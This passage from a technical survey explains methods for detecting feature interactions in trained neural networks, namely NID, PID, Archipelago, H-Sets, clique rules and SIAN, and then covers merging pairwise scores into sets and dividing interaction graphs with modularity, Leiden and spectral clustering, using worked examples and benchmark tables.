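In most trained networks no weight is exactly zero, so every input reaches every unit and the rule excludes nothing. NID therefore measures how strongly a unit combines a set of inputs and how much that unit can affect the output. It does this only at the first hidden layer, which keeps the computation small but can miss interactions that form in later layers. Suppose one first-layer unit copies x1, another copies x2, and a second-layer unit computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). On binary inputs the network computes x1 AND x2, but NID gives the pair a score of zero because no first-layer unit receives both inputs.

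### Scoring a set at one hidden unit

NID estimates the influence of the first-layer units by multiplying the absolute values of all the later weights:

z = |w_out| · |W_L| · … · |W_2|

Here W_2 to W_L are the weight matrices between the hidden layers, and w_out is the row of weights into the output. The result has one entry for each first-layer unit, equal to the product of the absolute weights along each path from that unit to the output, summed over all such paths.

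Suppose a unit feeds two second-layer units with weights 2 and −1, and these feed the output with weights 0.5 and 3. The products along the two paths are 1 and −3, and their absolute values add up to z = 4. Since the slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, a change of size h in the unit changes the output by no more than 4h. The actual maximum is 3h, lower than this bound, because the two paths have opposite signs.

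The score of a set I at one unit is the unit's influence times the smallest absolute weight from the set's members:

score(I) = z · min |wᵢ|, over all i in I

The minimum makes the score zero if any feature in the interaction has no connection to the unit, whereas the largest weight or the ordinary average would not. Tsang and colleagues compared six kinds of average on synthetic functions, and the minimum ranked more correct interactions ahead of the first false positive than the others did. They also fitted a quadratic function to a ReLU unit with two inputs and no bias. The coefficient of x1x2 was always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller weight, so for two inputs the minimum is a good approximation.

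### The greedy ranking

To find larger sets, NID sorts each unit's inputs by absolute weight. It takes the top two as a candidate, then the top three, and so on up to all the inputs. Each candidate's final score is the sum of its scores at the units that produced it.

Unit A has z = 2 and weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 from inputs 1 to 4. Its candidates are {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, with scores 1.4, 1.2 and 0.2. The sharp drop to 0.2 shows that input 4 barely takes part. At a single unit, however, a larger candidate can never score higher than a smaller one, so the pair ranks first.

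Adding up scores across units can reverse that order. Let unit B also have z = 2, with weights 0.6, 0.7, −0.9 and 0.1.

| Candidate | Unit A | Unit B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1.4 | not proposed | 1.4 |
| {2, 3} | not proposed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The top-scoring pair differs between the two units, but the top-scoring triple is the same, and it now ranks first. NID then drops the two pairs as redundant because, by heredity, the triple already implies them.

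With 100 inputs and 140 first-layer units, this procedure produces at most 13,860 candidates of all sizes, compared with 161,700 possible triples alone. But each unit's candidates are nested inside one another. Unit A, for example, can never produce {2, 3} or {3, 4}, however the rest of the network uses those inputs.

A simpler version of NID scores every pair of inputs at every unit and adds up each pair's scores, which gives an interaction graph directly. For units A and B, the edges 1–2 and 2–3 each have weight 2.6, the edge 1–3 has weight 2.4, and each edge to input 4 has weight 0.4.

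To decide how many of the ranked interactions to keep, Tsang and colleagues trained an additive model made of small networks, one for each input and one for each top-ranked set of interacting inputs. They added sets in rank order until the model predicted held-out data as well as the original network.

### Tests on synthetic functions

The main test used ten functions of ten inputs, F1 to F10, which mix pairwise and higher-order interactions. Tsang and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers on data from each function, using an L1 penalty to push unneeded weights towards zero, and then ranked all pairs of inputs. NID's average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the tree-based method of Sorokina and colleagues and 0.72 for two-way analysis of variance. In a larger test of NID, with 1,000 inputs and 950 true pairs, its AUC was 0.984.

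F6 was difficult for a version of the network that had a separate small network for each input. The purpose of these small networks was to absorb main effects, which can otherwise look like interactions. One term of F6 is

√(x8² + x9² + x10²)

When at least one of these inputs is near −1 or 1, a sum of three separate parabolas approximates the term well. The small networks learned the parabolas, so the interaction almost disappeared from the weights that NID uses. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.98 for a plain network.

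Both versions did poorly on F7, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.82, and so did the competing methods. F7 has a five-way term that depends on (x4x5x6x7x8)². For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average of that square is only 1/243, so the term hardly varies and its ten pairs are very weak. Weak pairs occur throughout the benchmark. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) measured the strength of all 104 true pairs in its version of the ten functions. Forty were weaker than 2% of the function's standard deviation, and 38 of those came from splitting a higher-order term into pairs.

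NID ranked about as many true higher-order interactions ahead of its first false positive as the tree-based method did, and ran orders of magnitude faster. It did much worse on data with multiplicative interactions of orders two to five that were not nested inside one another. There it found only 19% to 30% of the interactions at each order, while a method that assumed multiplicative interactions found at least 96%. Tsang and colleagues attribute the misses to nesting in NID's output, where every reported set was a subset or superset of another.

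NID also has trouble with x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3, the earlier example of three interacting pairs without a three-way interaction. The pairwise version often ranks such pairs perfectly, but the greedy version often reports a single three-way interaction instead. Tsang and colleagues leave open whether the ranking merges the pairs or the network has learned a three-way approximation.

### Real data and the 16-way interaction

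In California housing data, NID ranked the interaction between longitude and latitude highest, as expected, since house prices depend on location. For hourly bike rentals, it kept 12 interactions averaging 4.7 features each. Adding them to a model with only main effects closed about 99% of the accuracy gap between that model and the full network.

The result was less useful on the letter dataset, where the task is to tell the letters A–M from N–Z using 16 measurements of each letter's image. NID returned one interaction containing all 16 features, and adding a term for it made the additive model as accurate as the original network. But a term over all 16 features is itself an unrestricted neural network, like the original, so the additive model's accuracy is not evidence of a 16-way interaction.

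The greedy ranking also favours the full set, because that is the last candidate at every unit. A smaller set gains score only at units where its members have the largest weights. Suppose a first layer has 140 units of equal influence z, and each unit's 16 absolute weights are random numbers between 0 and 1. The smallest of the 16 averages 1/17, so the full set scores about 140/17, or 8.2, times z. Each of the 120 pairs is the top pair at about 1.2 units and scores about 1.0 times z on average. A network with random weights would therefore usually put the 16-way set first as well.

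The letter network was trained with an L1 penalty, and all of its pairwise scores were high, so it probably combines all 16 features in many of its units. This suggests dense interactions, but it doesn't identify any smaller groups to examine or establish a joint effect beyond that of the pairs.

### Persistence Interaction Detection

PID treats the network as a weighted graph, with a node for each input and unit and an edge for each weight. It divides each weight's absolute value by the largest absolute value, then lowers a threshold from 1 to 0, adding each edge when the threshold reaches its scaled weight. The approach comes from persistent homology, a branch of topology that ranks structures by how wide a range of scales they last over.

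At each first-layer unit, a set of inputs is "born" at the threshold where all its members connect to the unit, the unit connects to the output, and no other input has joined. The set "dies" when another input joins. Its persistence is the difference between the two thresholds, and its score is the sum of its squared persistence across all first-layer units.

Suppose unit A's weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 are the scaled weights, and the unit connects to the output at a threshold of 0.8. The pair {1, 2} is born at 0.7 and dies at 0.6, when input 3 joins, so its persistence is 0.1. The triple {1, 2, 3} lasts from 0.6 to 0.1, so its persistence is 0.5. The squared persistences are 0.01 and 0.25. PID ranks the triple first using this unit alone, whereas NID needed a second unit. NID scores a set by its smallest weight, while PID scores it by the gap between that weight and the next one down.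 If the unit connected to the output only at 0.3, the triple would last from 0.3 to 0.1 and the pair would never be born.

PID builds its candidates by adding inputs in order of weight, so, like NID, it can never generate {2, 3} at unit A.

Liu and colleagues prove that if PID detects a set both before and after a small change in the scaled weights, the set's score changes by at most a constant times the size of the change. This guarantee is loose, since the constant in their proof is 1,680 for a first layer of 140 units. It also doesn't cover a common kind of rescaling. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. NID's scores also stay the same, because the minimum doubles and the influence halves, but PID's scores can change, because the incoming edges appear earlier and the outgoing edges later.

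Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same trained networks, using F1 to F10 and several strengths of L1 penalty.

| Pairwise AUC | NID, weaker penalty | PID, weaker penalty | NID, stronger penalty | PID, stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F6 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.769 |
| F7 | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Average of all ten | 0.951 | 0.957 | 0.876 | 0.885 |

PID's average advantage is less than 0.01 in both settings, far smaller than the effect of the penalty. On five real datasets, Liu and colleagues added combined features from each method's top ten interactions to a random forest. PID's features did slightly better on four datasets and equally well on the fifth, but every difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

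### Limits of reading the weights

NID's influence score is an upper bound that ignores cancellation. The network ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) equals x1 + x2, which has no interaction, but each unit contributes 1, so the pair scores 2. Tsang and colleagues consider exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained network, but partial cancellation is hard to avoid. In their architecture, 120,000 paths lead from each first-layer unit to the output. If all the later weights had the same size and random signs, and every unit were active, the signed total would typically be about 350 times smaller than the bound. Overestimating every unit by the same factor would not change the ranking, but trained weights don't guarantee that the factor is the same.

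Both methods also ignore biases and which inputs occur. With binary inputs, the weighted sum at unit A lies between −0.7 and 1.6. Adding a bias of 1 makes the sum always positive, so the unit is linear and creates no interaction. With a bias of −2, the unit always outputs zero. NID and PID give it the same scores in both cases. Liu and colleagues describe a version of PID for single inputs that multiplies each weight by the activation entering it, so inactive units no longer count. They used it to map important pixels in images of clothing, in an experiment they call exploratory.

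The training penalty affects the results because it changes what the network learns. Under the stronger penalty in the table, plain networks also replaced the three-way term of F6 with separate curves, while their error on test data stayed below 0.01. A low score for that triple then correctly describes the network but not the function that produced the data. The kind of penalty seems to matter less than its strength. When Tsang and colleagues tuned six kinds of penalty separately, the average AUC stayed between 0.93 and 0.95.

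NID's bound doesn't carry over directly to a language model's attention heads, because it assumes that the weights between units are fixed and that each nonlinear function has a slope of at most 1. An attention head computes each word's weight from the input, then multiplies it by other quantities that also depend on the input. In a product uv, the effect of a small change in u is proportional to v, so no constant calculated from the trained weights alone can bound it for all inputs. A bound would need limits on the size of the activations. Language models also apply the same weight matrices at every position in a text, so the third word and the seventh don't have separate weights. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about images, where a fixed list of interacting pixels means little because objects appear in different places.

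### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test NID, mainly as a baseline. Gao and Sun compared it with other methods, though not PID, on twelve functions, including F1 to F10, using networks with SoftPlus units. They measured the share of true pairs that ranked in the top 15. NID scored 0.67, compared with 0.94 for Integrated Hessians, the derivative-based method from the previous section, and 0.95 for their own method, which measures interactions from the network's predictions. NID's bound holds for SoftPlus, whose slope is also below 1, but Tsang and colleagues developed and tuned NID on ReLU networks, so the change to SoftPlus may account for part of the gap.

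Gao and Sun note that the ten synthetic functions are also the benchmark for DIAMOND, a 2025 method that limits the share of false discoveries. But newer work may use methods other than NID to find interactions in real data. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies additive networks with terms over chosen groups of features, and uses SIAN to detect those groups automatically where necessary. NID still needs very little compute, since it requires no further runs once the network is trained, but Gao and Sun's results favour derivatives or predictions for building a pairwise graph.

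## Linking pairs and merging them into sets

To turn pairwise scores into an interaction graph, researchers must decide which examples the graph describes, how to treat negative scores, and how large a score must be to count as an edge. They then need a rule for merging edges into larger sets. In the running example, these choices determine whether the result is two groups of three features or one group of six.

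### One input or many

A graph of a single input shows which of its features interact. For text, a separate graph for each input is usually the only sensible choice, because the third word of one sentence is unrelated to the third word of another. In a table, each column means the same thing in every row, so averaging the scores over many rows gives one graph for the whole dataset.

Averaging can hide interactions that are strong but rare. Suppose one pair scores 1 in 2% of examples and 0 in the rest, while another pair always scores 0.05. The first pair averages 0.02, so a threshold of 0.03 drops it and keeps the second. Drawing a separate graph for each example, with a threshold of 0.1, would keep the first pair in the examples where it interacts.

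As a compromise, Cui and colleagues average within clusters of similar examples. To choose the number of clusters, they increase it until the ranking of the pairs stops changing much. Each cluster could also have its own graph, which they leave to future work.

### Positive and negative scores

A negative second difference can mean redundancy, as in an OR, but it can also mean that one feature reverses another. Suppose "good" raises a sentiment score by 1, "not" has no effect alone, and "not good" lowers the score by 1. The second difference is −1 − 1 − 0 = −2. A graph that keeps only positive scores would lose the link between "not" and "good".

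Taking absolute values or squares keeps both kinds of interaction, but the two can rank pairs differently when averaged over contexts. If one pair has second differences of 1 and 0 in two contexts, and another has 0.6 in both, the absolute values average 0.5 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, while the squares average 0.5 and 0.36. Squaring therefore gives more weight to interactions that are strong in a few contexts.

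### Choosing a threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed number, but which pairs pass it depends on the scale of the network's output, since doubling the output quadruples every squared score. Keeping a fixed number of top pairs avoids this problem, but it produces edges even for a network with no interactions.

Sometimes a gap in the scores offers a natural place to set the threshold. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, plotted the scores of single features, pairs and triples in bike-sharing data. The score for the pair of hour and working day was clearly separate from the main group. Without such a gap, a small change in the threshold can add or remove many edges.

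The right threshold also depends on whether the graph should describe the network or the data. If the network is deterministic, an exact second difference has no sampling error, so any non-zero value is a real property of the network and the threshold only decides which interactions are large enough to matter. Chance affects the results when the scores are estimated from sampled contexts, or when the graph is meant to describe the process that produced the data.

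### Scores from permuted targets

For questions about the data, a permutation test shows how large scores can get by chance. The researcher shuffles the target values among the examples, retrains the network and scores every pair. Repeating this many times gives a range of scores to compare with the real ones.

The more pairs are tested, the more chances there are of a false edge, so the threshold has to account for the number of pairs. One way to limit the chance of any false edge to 5% is to shuffle the dataset 19 times, record the highest score from each shuffle, and use the highest of those 19 scores as the threshold. If no interactions exist, the real data has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a score above that threshold. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair separately with a correction for that many comparisons would take about 99,000 shuffles.

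A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported edges that are false. If 100 pairs pass a threshold on the real data and 20 pass on average after shuffling, about 20% of the edges are probably false. *A Permutation Approach to Testing Interactions in Many Dimensions* (Simon and Tibshirani, 2012) introduces a permutation test for pairs of features whose correlation differs between two classes of data. In simulations, the test found more interactions at a lower false discovery rate than fitting a separate logistic regression to each pair, especially when the data contained main effects.

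Shuffling the targets removes main effects along with interactions, but the goal is to detect interactions in data that may have strong main effects. For this reason, *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes its permutation method, PINT, as a detection procedure and not a formal statistical test. It proves that the false-positive rate is at most α + ε, where α is the chosen rate and ε is an extra term that is zero if the learning algorithm is less likely to find a spurious interaction in the real data than in the shuffled data. The paper describes this condition as natural for most algorithms, because they tend to fit real effects instead of spurious ones.

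Neural networks may not always meet this condition. A network that fits two strong main effects imperfectly can make errors that look like an interaction, and the shuffled data has no main effects to cause such errors. A better comparison would fit an additive model first, shuffle only its residuals (the differences between the targets and the model's predictions), and add them back to the predictions. The new targets would keep the main effects but have no interactions.

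Either kind of shuffling requires retraining the network each time. This is feasible for a small network on tabular data, but not for a large language model.

### Archipelago

Archipelago, which Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures each pair in two contexts and averages the squares:

score(i, j) = ½ · [Δij(all others present)² + Δij(all others absent)²]

Many pairs share the same outputs, so this takes 10,102 runs of the network for 100 features. The method then joins overlapping edges into sets, which are the connected components of the graph. If 1–2 and 2–3 are edges, features 1, 2 and 3 form a set, even if 1–3 is not an edge.

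By heredity, an interaction can't be split between two sets if the graph contains all of its edges, but a set can be larger than any interaction inside it.

In the running example, f = x1x2x3 + x4x5x6 + 0.1·x3x4, each pair inside a triple has second differences of 1 and 0, so it scores 0.5. The bridge 3–4 has a second difference of 0.1 in both contexts and scores 0.01. The threshold alone decides the grouping:

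| Threshold | Sets | Sum of the sets' separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 2.1 |
| Between 0.01 and 0.5 | {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 2.0 |
| Above 0.5 | Six single features | 0 |

The last column provides a quick check for interactions between sets. Archipelago defines the effect of a set as the change in output when only that set is present. If no interaction crosses between sets, these effects add up to the total change, which is 2.1 here. The gap of 0.1 in the middle row comes from the bridge that the threshold removed. The check takes one run per set, but it can miss omitted interactions whose effects cancel.

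If the bridge's coefficient were 0.8 instead of 0.1, no threshold could keep the triples without also joining them. The bridge would score 0.64, more than the pairs inside the triples, because it appears in both contexts and each of those pairs appears in only one.

In their demonstrations, Tsang and colleagues kept the top three pairs in each sentence and the top five in each chest X-ray. Because k edges can connect at most k + 1 features, the largest possible set had four features for a sentence and six for an X-ray. In the running example, keeping the top five pairs recovers both triples, but keeping the top seven merges them.

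Tsang and colleagues tested the pairwise scores on four functions of 40 features. All six methods had AUCs of at least 0.94 on a function made of products. The other three functions contained ANDs of 20 features. On these, Archipelago had an AUC of 1.0, while the methods they could compare it with had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.56, about the same as random guessing.

These functions suit Archipelago because each AND can be detected when all its other features are present or all are absent. The Shapley interaction index's result probably also reflects too few samples, because an exact index would give each pair in one of these ANDs a score of at least 2/19 and rank it above the non-interacting pairs.

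The test measured how well the methods ranked pairs, not how well they formed sets. One of the functions combines an AND of features 1 to 20 with an AND of features 11 to 30. Even with a perfect ranking and the right threshold, Archipelago would merge all 30 features into one set, although features 1 and 30 never appear in the same AND.

Testing pairs in two contexts can also miss interactions that need some features present and others absent. For example, in x1x2x3(1 − x4), three features act together unless a fourth is present. The pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} each have a second difference of 0 in both contexts. The edges 1–4, 2–4 and 3–4 still appear, so joining overlapping edges recovers the whole set. With a further factor of (1 − x5), only the edge 4–5 remains, so the merged set omits features 1, 2 and 3.

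Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixtures are unlikely among more than three features, since a blank word or image patch should have no special meaning. To support this, they added random contexts to the average for a sentiment classifier and an image classifier, and the list of top pairs changed little after the first two. This is weak evidence, because each new context has less weight in the average and random contexts rarely reveal large ANDs.

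### H-Sets

A 224-by-224-pixel image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. Archipelago can't measure that many, so it works with larger image regions. *H-Sets*, a paper from April 2026, keeps individual pixels but explores only part of the graph, using the mixed second derivatives in the input Hessian.

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the image into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts.
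2. Start from the pixel that Integrated Gradients ranks highest within a segment.
3. Compute the Hessian entries between that pixel and all others, and add the pixels whose entries exceed a threshold μ. Repeat from the added pixels until the set reaches a maximum size.
4. Move to another segment, and stop after five sets.

The paper describes the segments as a way to keep each set mostly within one region, but in the printed algorithm, segments affect only the choice of starting pixels, and a set can grow into any part of the image.

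A new pixel needs a strong link to at least one pixel already in the set. *H-Sets* justifies growing its sets this way by heredity, but heredity would require links between all pairs. The rule is closer to Archipelago's, with a size limit added. Without that limit, two starting pixels in the same connected component would produce the same set.

As written, the rule also drops negative interactions, because it requires the Hessian entry, rather than its absolute value, to exceed μ. For the function x1x2(1 − x3) with all three inputs at 1, the entries are 0 for {1, 2} and −1 for the other two pairs, so the method would find no links even though the three features interact.

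The main tests used 1,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet (everyday photographs) or CUB (bird photographs), with four image classifiers on each dataset. The ROAD score measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell after noisy estimates replaced the pixels that an explanation ranked highest. H-Sets had the best score in all eight cases, by 0.01 to 0.05. On CUB, Integrated Gradients, which ignores interactions, came second for three of the four classifiers.

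The explanations were also among the sparsest, meaning they concentrated importance on few pixels. But their sparsity depends heavily on the limit on set size. Raising that limit from 250 to 5,000 pixels lowered the sparsity score from 0.99 to 0.85.

Other tests changed the starting pixels and the segmentation. The table gives averages over the four classifiers, where a higher ROAD score is better.

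| Method | Starting pixel | Segmentation | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Sets | Integrated Gradients | SAM | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| H-Sets | Integrated Gradients | Quickshift, an older method | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| H-Sets | Integrated Gradients | None | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| H-Sets | Random | SAM | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| H-Sets | Random | None | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | – | – | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Archipelago | – | – | 0.26 | 0.33 |

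The choice of starting pixels mattered more than the segmentation. With random starting pixels, H-Sets did worse on CUB than Integrated Gradients alone, so much of its advantage there comes from starting at pixels that already rank highly. On ImageNet, it still clearly outperformed Integrated Gradients with random starting pixels. Growing sets from the same starting pixels by distance alone would show how much the Hessian contributes.

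Changing μ from 0.1 to 0.8 had little effect. For one classifier on ImageNet, the ROAD score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 with no clear trend. The paper presents this as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of μ. However, enough pixels may pass even the highest threshold to fill the sets, in which case μ would hardly affect which pixels the method selects. ROAD also measures whether the selected pixels matter to the classifier, and pixels can matter without interacting.

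### Clique rules

A stricter approach requires a link between every pair of features in a set. Such a set is called a clique, and it is maximal if no other feature can be added to it while keeping every pair linked.

The FANOVA graph applies this idea to functional ANOVA. Two inputs share an edge if their total interaction index is above a threshold, and each maximal clique becomes one term in a simplified model. The graph comes from work by Muehlenstaedt on Gaussian processes, statistical models often used to approximate slow computer simulations. *Additive Kernels for Gaussian Process Modeling* (Durrande, Ginsbourger and Roustant, 2010) studies models with a separate term for each input, and refers readers to Muehlenstaedt's work for functions that also contain a limited number of interactions.

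If the graph has every real edge, heredity guarantees that each interaction lies inside a clique, so the function is a sum of terms, one for each maximal clique. In the running example, the maximal cliques are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4}, which match the three terms of the formula. The weak bridge forms its own set instead of merging the two triples. But a clique is only a candidate interaction, as the earlier example x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3 showed.

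Enouen and Liu's Sparse Interaction Additive Networks (SIAN) use a related rule but also measure larger sets directly. SIAN starts with single features and increases the set size by one at each step. A larger set becomes a candidate only if a large enough share of its subsets passed the threshold. SIAN then scores the candidate with a higher-order version of Archipelago, averaged over validation examples. For a triple, this version squares the amount by which one feature changes the second difference of the other two. The score is zero for x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3, so SIAN keeps the three pairs and rejects the triple.

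Enouen and Liu prove that the procedure finds every true interaction and its subsets, and nothing else, for functions of binary inputs. They assume exact outputs and scores averaged over all contexts. A set's score is then the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain the set, so a set can't score higher than any of its subsets. This guarantee doesn't hold for scores from only two contexts.

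In their experiments, Enouen and Liu set the required share of subsets to one half, which makes the rule less strict than a clique rule. In the running example, with all seven edges in the graph, six triples have at least two of their three edges and become candidates. Measuring these directly then rules out the four that aren't interactions. The looser rule also helps with x1x2x3(1 − x4), where measuring in two contexts finds only three of the six edges. A clique rule would miss the four-way interaction, but SIAN can reach it through the triples that contain feature 4 if each feature has a large enough main effect to pass the first step.

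After selecting the sets, Enouen and Liu trained an additive model with one small network for each set. The table shows the model's test error on three of their seven datasets as they allowed larger sets.

| Largest set allowed | Bike sharing | California housing | Song release year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 0.387 | 0.378 | 0.860 |
| 2 features | 0.127 | 0.302 | 0.842 |
| 3 features | 0.125 | 0.278 | 0.831 |
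| 5 features | 0.149 | 0.272 | 0.821 |
| Ordinary network | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.791 |

For bike sharing, pairs gave almost all the improvement, and allowing sets of up to five features made predictions slightly worse. The housing model improved with triples, including one it learned that combined latitude, longitude and the population of a census block.

The ordinary network remained best at predicting the release year of songs and at detecting Higgs bosons in simulated particle collisions. Enouen and Liu infer that these datasets contain important interactions among more than five features. But the ordinary network had much larger hidden layers than the networks in the additive model, and the selection procedure may have missed some smaller sets. Either could account for part of the difference.

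### How false edges accumulate

Joining all overlapping edges is fragile because a single false edge can merge two groups. With 100 features and no real interactions, a false-positive rate of 1% per pair gives about 50 false edges. Each edge has two ends, so the average number of edges per feature, called the average degree, is

0.01 × 99 = 0.99

An average degree of 1 is the point at which a large random graph begins to form a giant component, a connected group that contains a substantial share of all nodes. Above that point, the share S of nodes in the giant component satisfies

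S = 1 − e^(−cS)

where c is the average degree. The table applies this to 100 features, assuming that false edges occur independently. The formula is only approximate for such a small graph.

| False-positive rate per pair | False edges | Average degree | Features in the largest component | False triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 | 0.5 | A few | 0.02 |
| 1% | 50 | 1.0 | Roughly 20 | 0.16 |
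| 2% | 99 | 2.0 | About 80 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 248 | 5.0 | About 99 | 20 |

At a false-positive rate of 2%, Archipelago's merging rule would put about 80 unrelated features in one set, while a clique rule would report only one or two false triples. The problem grows with the number of features. With 1,000 features, the average degree reaches 1 at a rate of 0.1%.

Real groups make false edges more damaging. Suppose the 100 features form 20 real groups of five, and the graph contains all the real edges. Each group has 5 × 95 = 475 possible false edges to features outside it. Groups start merging on a large scale when they average one false edge each. That takes a false-positive rate of only 0.21%, or about ten false edges in total, since each one joins two groups. At a rate of 1%, a given group has less than a 1% chance (0.99⁴⁷⁵) of staying separate.

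False edges are unlikely to be fully independent. If one feature's scores are noisy, it may have false edges to many others and could connect several groups by itself.

Clique rules have the opposite weakness, because one missing edge breaks up a set. If a method detects each real edge independently with probability 0.9, it finds all ten edges in a group of five only 35% of the time. For a group of ten, with 45 edges, the chance is below 1%. Archipelago's rule would almost always keep that group together, since the remaining edges would still connect it. SIAN's rule, which requires half the subsets, falls between the two.

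### Overlapping groups

The rules also differ when a feature belongs to more than one interaction. The table shows the largest sets each rule finds if the graph has all the real edges and no false ones.

| Function | Archipelago | FANOVA graph | SIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2x3 + x3x4x5 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} | {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} |
| x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x4 + x1x4 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | Four pairs | Four pairs |
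| x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | Three pairs |

H-Sets gives the same results as Archipelago for these functions if all the inputs are positive and the sets stay below the size limit. Because it grows each set separately, it may put one pixel in several sets, but these overlaps depend on where the searches start and stop.

Tsang and colleagues merge overlapping interactions so that the resulting sets share no features. Such sets are easier to display, and their effects add up to the total change in output without counting any feature twice. This works well for a sentence with two or three distinct phrases. If many interactions overlap in a chain, merging produces one large set that gives little information about which features act together. Community detection may still be able to divide this set by using the edge weights.

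## Dividing an interaction graph into modules

Community detection, a family of methods from network science, can divide a connected graph into modules when most of its edge weight lies inside a few groups.

### Modularity

Modularity scores a division by comparing the edge weight inside modules with the weight that node degrees alone would produce. Let Aij be the weight of the edge between features i and j, ki the total weight of the edges at feature i (its degree), and m the total weight in the graph. If someone cut every edge in half and rejoined the ends at random, the expected weight between i and j would be about ki·kj/(2m). Modularity adds up the differences:

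Q = (1/2m) · Σ [Aij − ki·kj/(2m)], with the sum over all ordered pairs in the same module

An equivalent form is easier to compute by hand. If L is the edge weight inside a module and D is the sum of its members' degrees, then

Q = Σ [L/m − (D/2m)²], with the sum over modules

The running example has seven edges and therefore 14 edge ends. Each triangle contains three of the edges and seven of the ends. With unweighted edges, each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 5/28, so the two together score 5/14.

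| Division | Edges inside modules | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} | 6 of 7 | 5/14, or 0.36 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 3 of 7 | 0.08 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| Six single features | 0 of 7 | −0.17 |

A single group of all features always scores 0, because it contains all the edges and all the edge ends.

Maximizing modularity can separate groups that no threshold can. In the previous section's example with the stronger bridge, Archipelago gives the bridge a score of 0.64 and each edge inside the triangles a score of 0.5. Dividing the graph into the two triangles still gives the highest modularity, 0.32. The bridge would need a weight of about 1.6 before another division scored higher.

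Modularity is also less sensitive to false edges. In the earlier case of 100 features in 20 real groups of five, joining overlapping edges merged nearly all the groups at a false-positive rate of 1% per pair of features. Merging two typical groups increases modularity only if more than 1.24 edges link them, so one false edge isn't enough. About five of the 190 pairs of groups would have two or more false edges and could still merge.

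The formula requires nonnegative weights, so a graph with negative interactions needs absolute or squared scores, or a version of modularity for signed graphs. Modularity also can't separate features into modules unless some pairs interact more strongly than others. If all 120 pairs of 16 features interact equally strongly, dividing the features into two groups of eight scores −1/30, while keeping them in one group gives the highest possible score, 0.

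### The Leiden algorithm

Finding the division with the highest modularity is too slow for all but small graphs, so researchers use approximate methods. For many years they usually used the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between modules one at a time, then treats each module as a single node and repeats. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) found that up to 25% of Louvain's modules were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. This can happen when a node that held a module together moves to another module.

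Their Leiden algorithm adds a step that prevents this:

1. **Move.** Start with each feature in its own module. Visit the features in random order and move each one to the neighbouring module that raises the score most. Revisit a feature only if one of its neighbours has moved.
2. **Refine.** Inside each module, start again from single features and merge those that are well connected to one another. A module with a weak point may come apart here.
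3. **Aggregate.** Treat each refined part as one node, add up the weights between parts, and use the modules from step 1 as the starting division.
4. **Repeat** until no move improves the score.

Every decision in the first step uses the same calculation. Merging two groups a and b, with weight W between them, changes the score by

W/m − Da·Db/(2m²)

In the running example, grouping feature 1 with feature 2 raises the score by 0.10. Grouping it with feature 3 would raise the score by only 0.08, because feature 3 has a higher degree, so the algorithm groups features 1 and 2. Adding feature 3 to that pair then raises the score by 0.16, while grouping it with feature 4 would raise it by only 0.05, so feature 3 joins the pair. The second triangle forms in the same way. Merging the two triangles would lower the score by 0.36, so the algorithm stops.

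Traag and colleagues prove that Leiden's modules are always connected, and they found it faster than Louvain. Neither algorithm guarantees the highest possible score.

### Spectral clustering and the normalised cut

Another approach looks for the thinnest places to cut. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, use the normalised cut, which adds up the share of each module's edge weight that leaves it:

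n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the module) / (sum of its members' degrees), with the sum over modules

A low n-cut indicates a good division. Cutting the bridge in the running example gives 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29. Separating feature 1 from the rest gives 2/2 + 2/12, or 1.17, so the measure penalises cutting off single nodes. Dividing the n-cut by the number of modules gives the average share of a module's weight that crosses its boundary, which is 1/7 for the bridge cut.

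Spectral clustering approximately minimises the n-cut. It builds a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian from the edge weights and calculates the matrix's k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of modules wanted. Each eigenvector gives every node one number, so each node becomes a point with k coordinates. A standard clustering method, k-means, then groups nearby points.

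For the running example with k = 2, the first eigenvector gives every feature the same value and carries no information. The second gives these values, scaled so that the largest is 1:

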